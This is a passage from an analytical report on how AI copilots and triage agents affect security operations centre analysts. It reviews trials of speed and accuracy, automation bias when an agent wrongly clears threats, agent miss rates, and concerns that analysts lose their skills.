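The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports a trial of a different product, the AI analyst from Dropzone AI. The alliance is an industry association, and Dropzone is a corporate member that supported the project. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) says in its press release that Dropzone did not influence the content. Dropzone markets its product as an agent, but in this trial the product worked as a copilot because the participants gave the final verdict.

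The alliance randomly assigned 148 people with varying experience of SOC work to use Dropzone or work by hand with standard tools from Amazon and Microsoft. Each person investigated an alert about unauthorised access to online storage, then a series of failed logins that suggested somebody was trying stolen passwords. Dropzone users finished 45% faster on the first alert and 61% faster on the second.

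Analysts using AI were also right more often than those working by hand, by 97% to 68% on the first alert and 85% to 63% on the second, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025). The alliance advertises this as "22–29% more accurate", but those are percentage points, and the relative gains are 43% and 35%. Published accounts of the results disagree. The press release assigns the two gains to the wrong alerts. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* gives 86% and 81% for the manual group, which would shrink the gains to 11 and 4 points and would not match the advertised range.

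The alliance also concluded that the tool protects analysts from fatigue. It scored the completeness of each investigation against seven expected steps. From the first alert to the second, completeness fell by 29% for analysts working by hand and by 16% for Dropzone users. But two alerts are too little work to tell us much about fatigue. They were also different kinds of alert, so the second may have been harder to document fully.

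The Dropzone users and the people working by hand both rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4, even though those working by hand were wrong about a third of the time. The ratings are therefore weak evidence of whether anyone's confidence was justified, although Virtualization Review took them as a sign that the AI had not created false assurance.

### Resolution times in working organisations

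Microsoft researchers also studied organisations that adopted Security Copilot for real work. In November 2024, they reported that adoption was associated with a 30.13% fall in the average time to resolve a security incident.

Incidents might have become quicker to resolve everywhere, so comparing adopters before and after adoption would not be enough. A method called difference-in-differences corrects for this by removing the change seen among organisations that did not adopt. As an invented example, suppose adopters went from 10 hours per incident to 6.3, while the others went from 10 to 9. Adopters would have reached 9 hours too if they had followed the general trend, so the estimated effect of adoption is the 30% reduction from 9 hours to 6.3.

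The calculation removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as adopters being larger, and any change that affects both groups equally. It assumes that without Copilot the two groups would have followed the same trend. But an organisation that buys Copilot may also hire a new SOC manager or clean up its detection rules in the same quarter, and the estimate would include any resulting improvement. The researchers could not observe such changes, so they describe the 30% as an association rather than Copilot's effect.

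Another weakness of resolution time is that it improves whenever analysts close incidents sooner, even if they close them wrongly. In *Generative AI in Live Operations*, Bono, Grana and colleagues (2025) added a partial check, the probability that a closed incident is reopened. They also measured the number of alerts per incident, the time to classify a data-loss alert (a warning that confidential files may be leaving the organisation) and the time to resolve conflicting device policies. All four measures improved with adoption, but the researchers again warned that unobserved factors prevented them from concluding that adoption caused the improvements.

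Fewer incidents may have been reopened because analysts made fewer mistakes, or because fewer people took a second look. An incident closed by mistake stays closed if nobody discovers the intrusion. Customers also don't always see the caution attached to these results. A Microsoft brochure describes the first result as a 30% reduction that organisations "report", and states as fact that Copilot reduces alerts per incident by 23%.

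### What analysts do with the output

Studies inside SOCs give a better idea of what analysts ask for and what they keep. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 questions that 45 analysts put to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts worked at eSentire, a company that runs security monitoring for others. The model had no access to the internet or the SOC's systems, so analysts had to paste in whatever they wanted explained.

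The analysts mostly asked what a command or log entry meant, or for help with wording. They rarely asked for a verdict, and Singh and colleagues concluded that analysts made the decisions themselves. Use grew over the ten months, although a few enthusiasts accounted for much of it. According to CSIRO, the Australian research agency behind the study, analysts preferred evidence and context to recommendations.

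Asking for an explanation is safer than asking for a verdict, but a wrong explanation can still lead the analyst to a wrong verdict. If the model describes a command that downloads malware as a routine update, the analyst will probably decide that the alert is harmless. The researchers used GPT-4's answers only to understand the questions, so the study cannot show how often this happened. It also does not measure productivity, which CSIRO left to a later two-year phase.

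Banstola and colleagues built the assistant themselves. Two doctoral students joined a large university's SOC as Tier 1 analysts and, over about fourteen months, designed an AI companion around their work. Given a ticket, it looks up the addresses involved, finds the device and its owner, and drafts a report in the SOC's usual format. It can read from other systems but not change them, so a failed investigation only wastes time.

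For the last four months, experienced analysts could choose to use the companion. Six did, and the researchers compared its drafts with the analysts' closing reports on 108 tickets. The analysts reused some or all of the text in 98 reports (91%), agreed with the companion's verdict on 72 tickets (67%) and kept its recommendation on 74 (69%).

Analysts worked only three tickets with the companion in the first four weeks, and one insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. The researchers then made the companion attach a screenshot of each page it had consulted, as analysts do in their own reports. Use rose to 48% of the SOC's tickets over the last four weeks. Banstola and colleagues concluded that analysts adopt output they can verify quickly.

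A screenshot shows that a lookup took place, but not that the conclusion follows from it. In one ticket, the alert's reference notes linked to a known malware sample as an example. The companion looked up the sample and then reported it as though it were on the user's computer. A screenshot of that lookup would have been genuine. The analyst closed the ticket as benign despite the companion's report.

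The published counts allow a fuller comparison of the verdicts.

| Companion's draft verdict | Tickets | Analyst closed as benign | Analyst left uncertain | Analyst closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts changed 36 of the companion's verdicts, so they were not accepting everything it wrote. But 34 of the changes were towards "benign", and no analyst overturned a "benign" verdict. Many of the changes were sensible. Fifteen of the tickets that went from "uncertain" to "benign" involved a tunnelling service that students on a university network often set up. The analysts knew this, but the companion lacked that information.

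The 38 benign verdicts may all have been right too, but no independent reviewer reinvestigated those tickets. In these records, a missed intrusion would look the same as a correct benign verdict.

Banstola and colleagues think their observations ease the worry that analysts trust AI too much, citing the changed verdicts and the mistakes that analysts caught. One mistake was a web address that looked like any other finding in the draft, and the analyst learned that the companion had made it up only by asking where it came from. Analysts sent follow-up messages on just 17 of the 108 tickets. They may have read the other drafts carefully, but the records can't show whether they did. Managers had also given only experienced staff access to the companion so that mistakes would be less likely to slip through, a safeguard that a SOC loses if it gives its copilot to beginners.

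The reported time savings of 30–50% apply to the three heaviest users. One closed tickets in a median of 7.6 minutes and estimated that a typical ticket took about 15 minutes by hand. Another took 20.6 minutes with the companion and had estimated 8 minutes for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one, so it is hard to tell whether that analyst saved any time.

The sevenfold exaggeration in Microsoft's trial is a reason for caution about such estimates. On the other hand, the companion's timer kept running while analysts dealt with interruptions, so the measured times overstate how long the work took. One analyst said they used the time saved to examine tickets in more depth, and later said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

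*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, describes a small earlier experiment in which two of the researchers handled eight tickets twice each, once by hand and once with the AI. They reported an average time saving of about 40%, and their total time fell by 36%.

The AI cut investigation time by 56% when the manual investigation came first but by only 4% when it came second, because whoever repeated a ticket already knew what was in it. Comparing only first attempts avoids that problem. Those averaged 16 minutes by hand and 10 with the AI, a saving of 37%, but there were only four tickets for each method and the test subjects had built the tool.

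### Which studies could have caught over-reliance

An improvement in average accuracy can hide over-reliance. Suppose analysts working alone judge 70 of 100 alerts correctly and a copilot judges 90 correctly. Analysts who copy the copilot every time will also get 90 right, and a trial would show a 29% improvement in their accuracy. But they will get none of the ten alerts right where the copilot is wrong, though they might have got about seven right alone. Researchers have to know the right answers and look at those alerts separately to find that loss.

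| Study | Seller's role | Time with the tool | Could it have caught over-reliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges and colleagues | Vendors competed, the Navy paid | Several staged investigations | Partly, through faults that people left in the tickets |
| Edelman and colleagues | Microsoft ran it | One test | On multiple-choice questions, if analysed by whether Copilot was right, but not in the summaries |
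| Bono and Xu | Microsoft ran it | About two hours | As above |
| Microsoft's comparisons of adopters | Microsoft ran them | Ongoing live use | No, although reopened incidents give a weak hint |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Dropzone supported it | Two alerts | Yes, if Dropzone was sometimes wrong and the analysis separated those cases |
| Singh and colleagues | None for the model, eSentire was the host | Ten months | No |
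| Banstola and colleagues | The builders ran it | Up to four months | Only in part, because nobody independently checked the verdicts analysts accepted |

Kramer and colleagues' test could also have caught it, if they counted how many of the model's errors survived the analysts' editing.

The clearest warning sign comes from the oldest study, in which Bridges and colleagues gave people tools that filled in tickets badly. The finished tickets were still worse than those done by hand. This is consistent with over-reliance, though participants may also have been short of time or unsure which fields to complete.

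On Microsoft's multiple-choice questions about the facts of the incident, professionals scored 3.13 with Copilot and 3.15 without it. Copilot may have made no difference, or it may have helped with some questions and misled people on others. A breakdown by question would help to tell which. Similarly, 15% of Dropzone users reached the wrong conclusion about the failed logins, and it matters a great deal whether the tool misled them or they rejected a correct finding.

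The choice of cases limits these trials too. Both of Microsoft's security scenarios were real attacks, and the Cloud Security Alliance chose alerts where a person has to confirm a malicious finding, so analysts who tended to agree that something was wrong would have done well in either trial. Neither tested whether analysts would reject a false verdict of "harmless", and accepting such a verdict lets an intruder stay.

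The language models available in late 2026 are also far more capable than those used in most of these trials. Microsoft ran its first trials in 2023 and early 2024. Newer copilots probably make fewer mistakes, so the average gain may now be larger than those trials found. But analysts would also be more likely to miss the mistakes that remain, because people are worse at noticing rare things.

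## Do analysts catch the machine's mistakes?

Analysts catch some of an AI's mistakes, but they are much worse at catching the mistake of calling a threat harmless. The best evidence comes from a Microsoft trial in which professional analysts judged suspicious emails with an AI agent's help. When the agent cleared a malicious email, analysts who saw its verdict missed the threat 46% of the time, while analysts working without the agent missed 17% of such emails. Microsoft's researcher concluded that people don't need to look at emails an agent calls harmless, but that follows only if the agent misses very few threats.

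### Following the machine and looking away from it

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system without checking other evidence. It leads to errors of commission, in which an analyst follows a wrong verdict, and errors of omission, in which an analyst fails to act because the system raised no alert.

Either error could happen with the São Paulo login. If the agent labels it an attack and the analyst locks the account without checking the accountant's calendar, which shows a trip to Brazil, the analyst makes an error of commission. If there really is an intruder and the agent's report covers the login but not the mailbox, an analyst who never checks whether the intruder is forwarding messages makes an error of omission. Accepting a mistaken written verdict of "harmless" has elements of both, because the analyst follows bad advice by doing nothing.

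A related problem is complacency, which means checking a machine less often than one should. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias and concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete for attention with the automated one. An analyst with forty alerts waiting and an agent that is usually right has good reason to work on the alerts instead of checking the agent.

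The review found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals. Telling analysts to double-check the AI, or adding a second reviewer, may therefore help less than a manager expects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the review alongside newer work on automation bias in national security.

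### Microsoft's phishing trial

Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent sorts emails that employees have reported as suspicious. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, James Bono of Microsoft describes how 167 security analysts from outside the company each judged 25 such emails as malicious or not malicious. The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of which expert graders found malicious. For each email, analysts could open a folder with screenshots, the text, the links, pictures of the pages behind the links and cleaned copies of any attachments. They could not go back and change an answer.

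Chance decided which of three groups each analyst joined:

- The Control group (52 people) worked through the emails in random order and heard nothing about AI.
- The Aware group (56 people) saw the agent's verdict on each email and a short explanation. The emails that the agent called malicious came first.
- The Blind group (59 people) had the same order as the Aware group, but saw no verdicts and did not know that an AI had sorted the queue.

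The agent had judged all 93 emails correctly, so Bono had to plant mistakes to see how analysts would handle them. To create a missed threat, Bono changed the verdict on a malicious email to "not malicious" and attached the agent's explanation for a similar harmless email. For instance, a fake Microsoft 365 message carried the explanation written for a genuine one. For false alarms, Bono did the reverse, changing the verdict on a harmless email to "malicious" and attaching the explanation for a similar malicious email.

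Every queue contained one missed threat and one false alarm, so the Aware group saw five "malicious" verdicts, four of them correct, followed by 20 "not malicious" verdicts, 19 of them correct. Bono told the group that, on a very large sample, 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

Pay depended on accuracy and speed. Analysts earned four points for each malicious email they identified and one point for each harmless one. Bono multiplied each person's points percentile by their speed percentile, then paid $85 to the top tenth, $70 to the second tenth, $55 to the third, and $35 to everyone else who made an honest effort.

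This scheme made copying the agent a good strategy. Someone who repeated all 25 verdicts without opening any emails would have quickly scored 35 out of a possible 40 points. The published percentages imply averages of about 33 points in the Aware group and 29 in the Control group. The trial put analysts under some pressure to agree with the agent, as a SOC does when it judges staff by how quickly they close alerts.

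### Where the gains came from

Bono calculated the main results as if the SOC used a resolve-benign protocol, which closes the emails the agent judges "not malicious" without an analyst seeing them, as Microsoft's product already does. The analysts in the trial judged all 25 emails, but Bono counted their decisions only on the emails the agent had flagged and used the agent's verdicts for the rest.

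On that basis, the Aware group found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of analyst time as the Control group. Bono attributes 83% of this gain to the shorter queue and 17% to the verdicts and explanations. The shorter queue helps because about one in 8.5 of the original emails was malicious, so if an agent picks out exactly those, an analyst sees 8.5 times as many threats per email opened. With a less accurate agent and a queue in which a fifth of the emails were malicious, the gain fell to 3.1 times.

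Accuracy also improved. The average F1 score was 0.53 for the Control group and 0.93 for the Aware group, a gain of 77% after Bono adjusted for experience. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only when both precision and recall are high. Precision is the share of emails analysts call malicious that really are, and recall is the share of malicious emails they catch. The set-up again contributed to the gain, because the agent made no mistakes on the original emails, so analysts who saw only what it flagged had no harmless emails to misjudge.

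A fairer test assumes an agent with 80% precision and recall, which Bono says is close to Microsoft's measurements on large samples. The F1 score still rose by 48%, because analysts raised far fewer false alarms. But average recall was lower in the Aware group (70%) than in the Control group (79%). After the adjustment for experience, the estimated fall in recall was four percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.497).

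The fall in recall might be due to chance, but a trial of this size could miss a real loss of several points, so the result does not show that recall held steady. Bono nevertheless reads it as no loss of protection. Bono's research question gave a band of three percentage points either side of the manual result as an example of acceptable protection, and the estimated fall is outside that band.

### What analysts did when the agent was wrong

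To see how the agent affected people's judgement, Bono also compared the two groups on the whole queue, including the emails that a resolve-benign protocol would have hidden.

| The agent's verdict | What the analyst did | Aware group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correctly | Called it malicious | 88% | 82% |
| "Malicious", wrongly | Called it malicious | 54% | 48% |
| "Not malicious", correctly | Called it harmless | 86% | 65% |
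| "Not malicious", wrongly | Called it harmless, missing the threat | 46% | 17% |

(The Control group never saw the verdicts. Its column gives what those analysts decided about the same categories of email.)

The agent's "not malicious" verdicts swayed analysts whether or not the verdicts were right. Their trust in these verdicts led them to wrongly flag fewer harmless emails (14%, compared with 35% in the Control group), but also to miss many more of the planted threats.

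The "malicious" verdicts made no significant difference, so Bono concludes that analysts were not rubber-stamping them. That seems plausible, because a "malicious" verdict gives the analyst something to check, such as the suspicious link in the explanation, while a "not malicious" verdict leaves the analyst to search for a threat the agent has ruled out. Bono adds that the Aware group spent 53% longer on malicious emails, but the times behind that figure are inconsistent with the overall average of about 50 seconds per email, so it adds little support.

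The evidence on false alarms is weak, though. Each analyst saw only one false alarm, so the comparison rests on about 50 answers per group. By a rough calculation, the true difference could be anywhere from 13 percentage points fewer mistakes with the agent to 25 points more. The emails used in this comparison also seem to have been hard, since almost half of the Control group got theirs wrong without AI.

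For missed threats, the same calculation gives a range of about 12 to 46 points around the measured difference of 29. Some effect is therefore very likely, but its size is uncertain, and trust in the verdicts may not explain all of it. The Aware group saw the planted threat somewhere among the last 20 emails, where it was the only malicious one. The Control group saw its emails in random order, with the planted threat and four other malicious emails spread among them. People are worse at finding rare things, so the Aware group might have missed more threats even without seeing any verdicts.

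The Blind group could settle this, because it had the same order but no verdicts. Bono uses that group to divide up the productivity gain but doesn't report how many planted threats it missed.

Telling people how reliable the agent was did not solve the problem. Tilbury and Flowerday (2024), in *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*, reviewed 48 articles and recommended that tools disclose their accuracy to analysts. The Aware group knew that about one "not malicious" verdict in 20 was wrong, and it had 20 such verdicts to check. The warning may have helped, but the trial had no group that saw the verdicts without the accuracy figures.

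### Should anyone read the harmless pile?

Bono takes the table as support for closing "not malicious" emails without showing them to analysts, arguing that if analysts mostly agree with the agent about those emails, showing them adds little protection. But 54% of the Aware group caught the planted threat, so whether to show these emails also depends on how many threats the agent misses and how much work it takes to look for them.

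If an agent with 80% precision and recall checks 1,000 reported emails, 120 of which are malicious, it flags 96 malicious emails and 24 harmless ones. It passes the other 880 as harmless, including 24 threats. The table uses the trial's error rates and average times to estimate what happens to those 880.

| What the SOC does with the 880 emails | Threats caught, of 24 | False alarms | Analyst time |
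|---|---|---|---|
| Closes them unseen | 0 | 0 | None |
| Has analysts review them with the agent's verdict showing | 13 | 120 | 12 hours |
| Has analysts review them without the verdict | 20 | 300 | 14 hours |

Reviewing with the verdict showing takes nearly an hour of work and produces about nine false alarms for each threat caught. The trial's scoring counts a threat as four points and a harmless email as one, so the reviewers would gain 52 points and lose 120. A SOC may well weigh these differently, because one stolen password can let an intruder into the whole company, whereas a false alarm on an email often takes a few minutes to handle. Bono notes that large organisations receive hundreds or thousands of reported emails a week, so 12 hours of reviewing would be about a third of one analyst's week.

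Analysts catch more threats when they can't see the machine's verdict, but they also raise two and a half times as many false alarms. The estimates of 20 and 13 are probably both too high. Threats made up a fifth of the emails in the trial but would make up less than 3% here, and analysts working through hundreds of harmless emails would miss more of the rare threats.

Some organisations can therefore justify closing the 880 unseen on grounds of cost. Assisted analysts would still catch about half of what the agent missed, so their tendency to agree with it too readily is a poor reason to remove them.

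On the same figures, human review of the emails the agent flags would remove about as many real threats as false alarms. Analysts would rightly clear about 11 of the 24 false alarms, but they would also wrongly clear about 12 of the 96 real threats, lowering recall from the agent's 80% to 70%. On these numbers, a SOC that cares more about missed threats than false alarms would do better to accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts without review.

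That conclusion probably wouldn't apply to most SOCs, because the trial's analysts came from outside Microsoft, did not know the recipients, and spent less than a minute on each email. An in-house analyst might recognise a supplier's odd-looking invoice as genuine, or phone the person who reported it. The result is still a reason not to assume that human review always adds accuracy.

### How much an agent misses

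The case for closing emails without human review gets stronger as the agent's recall rises. If the agent caught 97% of the 120 threats, it would miss about four, and assisted reviewers would spend about six hours for each one they recovered. If it caught only 60%, it would miss 48, and reviewers would spend half an hour for each one they recovered.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents miss on a different job, triaging alerts from a company network. The researchers replayed four days of recorded activity, including a staged attack, through a working SIEM. An agent received one alert at a time, searched the SIEM for evidence and decided whether to close the alert or pass it to an analyst. The researchers tested five common ways of organising the agent's reasoning on the same 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came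 from the attack.

The best of the five agent designs missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70.2%. Their investigation records show that this was partly because the agents tended to treat empty search results as evidence that an alert was harmless, although they might have searched for the wrong thing. When searches came back empty, four of the five designs closed at least 88% of the attack alerts. The agents also made about as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one, even though nobody would check the closed ones.

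The agents also could not reliably catch their own mistakes. One design reviewed its own decisions, correcting 16 errors but turning 79 correct decisions into errors. Another wrote itself checking questions, which corrected 25 errors but introduced 132. Tsegai and colleagues found that these reviews often reinterpreted evidence the agent already had instead of looking for more. Analysts who read only the agent's report are similarly limited to the evidence it gathered. "No related activity found" looks reassuring unless they ask which searches the agent ran.

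The researchers then built a sixth design, AIDA, which splits the work among several agents. One group gathers evidence and commits to a verdict, another agent argues against it, and a third, the Judge, decides between them or asks for more evidence. The Judge requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent analysts 18.4% of all alerts, compared with 8.5–14.0% for the earlier designs.

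AIDA's 3.1% miss rate is weak support for closing alerts unseen, because the test was easier than it sounds. Two detection rules, both triggered by failed requests to a web server, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones in the sample. A filter that escalated those two rules and closed everything else would have missed only 2% of the attack alerts. The researchers also designed AIDA after studying failures on the same alerts, so its score is weak evidence of how it would handle quieter attacks. The earlier designs' 40% miss rate is harder to excuse, since they failed on alerts that a simple filter would have sorted correctly.

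The choice of model matters as well as the design. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) gave several models 135 alerts to sort into real and false. GPT-5 recognised nearly all the false alarms, while the much smaller GPT-4o-mini recognised only 14 of the 30 in one of the two sets. The weaker model's mistakes were mostly false alarms that it marked as real, and these reach an analyst who may recognise them. A model that passes on fewer alerts gives analysts less work, but a larger share of its mistakes will be real alerts marked as false.

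### Does expertise protect people?

Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts, but later work suggests that experts doing their own jobs show much less of it. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, tried to explain why experiments with AI advisers have had conflicting results. They counted nine that found automation bias and four that did not.

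Many of the studies that found automation bias recruited online workers for tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Others gave experts unfamiliar work, such as having medical students label the topics of articles. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker when experts did something close to their real job, and all four studies that found no bias tested experts this way. Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that people with no reason to care about the answer do the minimum and accept what the AI offers.

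Microsoft's trial falls between these groups. Its participants were security professionals doing a familiar kind of task, but they worked on strangers' emails and their pay favoured speed. Analysts in their own SOC might do better, but those in Banstola's university SOC never overturned a "benign" verdict from their AI companion, rightly or wrongly.

A military comparison also points to training or motivation. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries. Each person looked at ten pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

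On the easier pictures, where people could check the advice themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of trials and the general public in 9.0%. These are percentages of all trials, including those where the AI was right. Among trials with wrong advice, after adjusting for differences such as skill in the practice rounds, the estimates are 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

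Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' education in military decisions and AI may explain the gap, but they did not test this. Cadets also differ from the public in their reasons for taking part and their choice of career, and they took the test in 2025, three years after the public did. Stated confidence swayed the cadets too. They changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, although in this experiment that label was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

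The experiment measured only errors of commission, because cadets could revise an answer only after receiving advice. It doesn't show whether they would notice something the AI had failed to mention, and there is reason to doubt it. According to Ziadeh and Knoche, fatigue can lead people searching through text or images to look only at what the AI has highlighted.

Trusting a machine too little can be just as dangerous. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. In their own experiment, people rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and the rate was almost the same for cadets and the public. That figure looks inflated because the number of trials behind it is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. It therefore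 seems to include people who had nothing to reject because their first answer already matched the advice.

Local knowledge may help analysts catch the AI's mistakes more than general expertise does. One SOC manager described an AI that kept flagging the company's nightly backups because large encrypted transfers at night resemble data theft. Anyone who knew the backup schedule would have spotted the mistake. That knowledge would help less if the AI cleared an attack that used tools nobody in the SOC had seen before.

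### What practitioners worry about

Thurner, Jost and colleagues report the backup story in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026). Between January 2025 and April 2026, they interviewed 25 people from SOCs in 17 organisations, including analysts, engineers, managers and people who test defences by attacking them. Each interviewee rated five risks of using language models in a SOC. Over-reliance received the highest rating in almost every interview, above hallucination, in which a model makes things up.

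Participants mostly blamed over-reliance on people and working conditions. Thurner and colleagues sorted their explanations into seven causes:

- **Lack of expertise:** analysts who know less about a subject trust suggestions about it more.
- **Familiarisation:** constant use makes people less able to check independently.
- **Normalisation:** as trust grows, people drift into accepting answers uncritically.
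- **Time pressure:** with a heavy workload, accepting the answer is a shortcut.
- **Burnout and fatigue:** tired people have less energy for critical thought.
- **Presentation:** a model can give a coherent explanation for a wrong answer.
- **Shared decisions:** people feel less accountable when an AI has helped them decide.

Microsoft's trial contained at least two of these, time pressure and convincing explanations, but Bono did not vary either one, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. Familiarisation and normalisation develop over months, so they would need a much longer study. One manager in the interviews described how people find that AI works well in everyday life, begin to trust it at work, skip one review because it is easier, and then skip more. A few participants admitted that they did not always check a model's output themselves. Most still favoured having a person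 verify it, and some described this as standard practice in their SOC.

These are opinions about risk, and the interviewers helped to shape them by having participants choose from a prepared list that described over-reliance as a threat to necessary oversight. The participants were volunteers, mostly from Western Europe, with an interest in language models. Their opinions still fit the experimental evidence well, including their belief that the worst result of over-reliance is a missed attack.

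That belief is a change from the older complaint about endless false alarms. "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks," said the chief information security officer of a company with more than 150,000 employees. The company already uses a language model to help triage "impossible traveller" alerts, like the one the São Paulo login set off. The model spares analysts from reviewing many alerts caused by harmless trips and VPN connections, but if it attributes a real intruder's login to one of these, the analyst has to notice the mistake.

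One engineer argued that over-reliance would stop mattering if models never made mistakes. But while models still make mistakes, improving them may make people less watchful. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Missed attacks can still become rarer overall. But a SOC that expects its analysts to catch 83% of the model's misses, the share of planted threats the Control group caught, may find that they catch closer to half.

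Most participants wanted models to raise an alarm when in doubt and leave the final check to a person. Bono's findings fit this preference, because analysts were no more likely to accept a false "malicious" verdict when the agent suggested it, though the test was too small to be sure. Raising more alarms also puts more false ones in the analysts' queue, which is the problem most SOCs bought the AI to solve.

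## Does automation erode analysts' skills?

An analyst has to be able to investigate without an automated tool to catch its wrong verdicts. Automation probably slows beginners' learning when it does their work for them. The evidence that experienced people lose skills is weaker and contradictory, and almost all the measurements come from other jobs. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested SOC analysts without their AI tools before and after a period of relying on them.

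### The work that is left over

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. The paper mainly covers industrial plants where computers handled routine control and operators stepped in when something went wrong. Designers automated what they understood and left people "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate", which are often the rare, abnormal cases. An operator who takes over during a fault needs more skill than usual, but has spent months watching a screen instead of practising.

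Knowledge fades, as manual skill does. People recall knowledge quickly only if they use it often, and they build it by acting on it and finding out whether they were right. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace this practice. An out-of-practice operator may also be unable to tell whether an odd reading means the plant is faulty or they have just made a clumsy adjustment. Similarly, an analyst whose search for the São Paulo intruder returns nothing may not know whether there was nothing to find or the search was wrong.

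The damage can take years to show. Bainbridge noted that the first people to supervise automated plants had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. The analysts at the university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied may belong to that first generation. Those who recognised the students' tunnelling service as harmless had all worked there for at least six months. An analyst who had used the AI companion since their first day might not have done so.

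Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in operator training. That investment would reduce the savings for a company that automates to save money.

The deskilling argument rests mostly on general psychology, and a SOC differs from a chemical plant. Bainbridge accepted that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice. ExtraHop's finding that people still resolve 68% of detections suggests that many analysts also get that practice, for now. But if an agent closes the alerts caused by harmless travel and VPN connections, the remaining cases are no longer a representative sample, and analysts may lose their sense of what an ordinary login looks like.

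### What repeated phishing cases teach

A SOC can lose skill in three ways. Trained analysts get rusty, newcomers never learn, or the organisation loses the people who could teach them. Rusty analysts may recover their skills with practice, but newcomers would need to learn them from scratch. Without experienced people to teach them, the SOC may not notice what its staff can't do.

Junior analysts have long learned the job through routine triage. Help Net Security's *Many expect AI in the SOC to make entry jobs harder* describes a junior analyst working the same phishing lure dozens of times and eventually learning what normal looks like.

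Suppose a new analyst receives a reported email warning that the recipient's Microsoft 365 password expires today. The analyst checks the sender's real address, opens the link in an isolated browser and finds a copy of the company's login page. Then they look up the web address's registration date, search for other recipients and check whether anyone who clicked has had a strange sign-in since.

By the thirtieth such email, the analyst has learned things the playbook doesn't mention: the company's genuine password notices never contain a link, the marketing department's mailing service produces sender addresses that look fake but are harmless, and a strange sign-in sometimes follows a click. When the São Paulo alert arrives, this analyst will think of searching the accountant's inbox for a phishing email. An analyst who has read thirty summaries headed "credential phishing" may know the category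 just as well, but has had less practice at deciding where to look next.

### What SOC staff and Gartner expect

The most direct evidence from SOCs is a survey by Swimlane, which sells security automation. It polled 500 security staff in the UK and the US in August and September 2026, all at organisations that already used AI. TechCentral.ie reports that 62% said AI was helping them develop their skills and 24% said it was limiting them. Job satisfaction had improved for 92% of those who said AI was helping and 91% of those who said it was limiting them, so a manager can't use morale to judge whether staff are learning.

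These are opinions about learning, and the company that collected them has an interest in the answer. People may not notice that they failed to learn a skill, and respondents may have had different skills in mind. Nearly six in ten said AI had given SOC workers new opportunities to practise strategic decision-making, which is a different skill from reading a sign-in log.

According to Infosecurity Magazine, 92% of survey respondents were confident they could identify an incorrect or incomplete AI recommendation. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts who saw a false "not malicious" verdict caught the threat only 54% of the time. The two groups were different, but the gap is wide enough that analysts' confidence in their own skill is a poor substitute for testing it.

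In the survey, 37% of respondents expected employers to demand more of entry-level applicants, and another 10% expected juniors to have fewer opportunities to gain experience. Only 1% thought the career path for juniors would stay largely unchanged.

Gartner analyst Pete Shoard predicted in The Nation (Thailand)'s *Can security operations ever be fully autonomous?* (2025) that 75% of SOC teams will see their foundational analysis skills erode by 2030. He argues that as business leaders push for automation to cut costs, training moves away from learning on the job towards data entry and building automated processes, and expertise in analysing threats becomes concentrated at vendors and outsourcing firms.

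Each step is plausible, but the article gives no measurements and doesn't explain how the 75% was calculated or how much skill a team must lose to count. If expertise does move to outsourcing firms, a single company may lose it while the profession keeps it. The company would still have no one who knows which of its suppliers send odd-looking invoices.

Gartner also forecasts a shortage of senior staff. In Security MEA's *Security Skills Gap to Leave One-Third of Senior Roles Vacant by 2028*, Shoard and Jeremy D'Hoinne argue that fewer junior posts will mean fewer people with the experience to become incident responders or threat hunters. Gartner's *AI’s Double-Edged Sword* adds that mentoring weakens when juniors learn mainly from AI tools and seniors depend on AI for complex work.

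### Do experienced people lose their skills?

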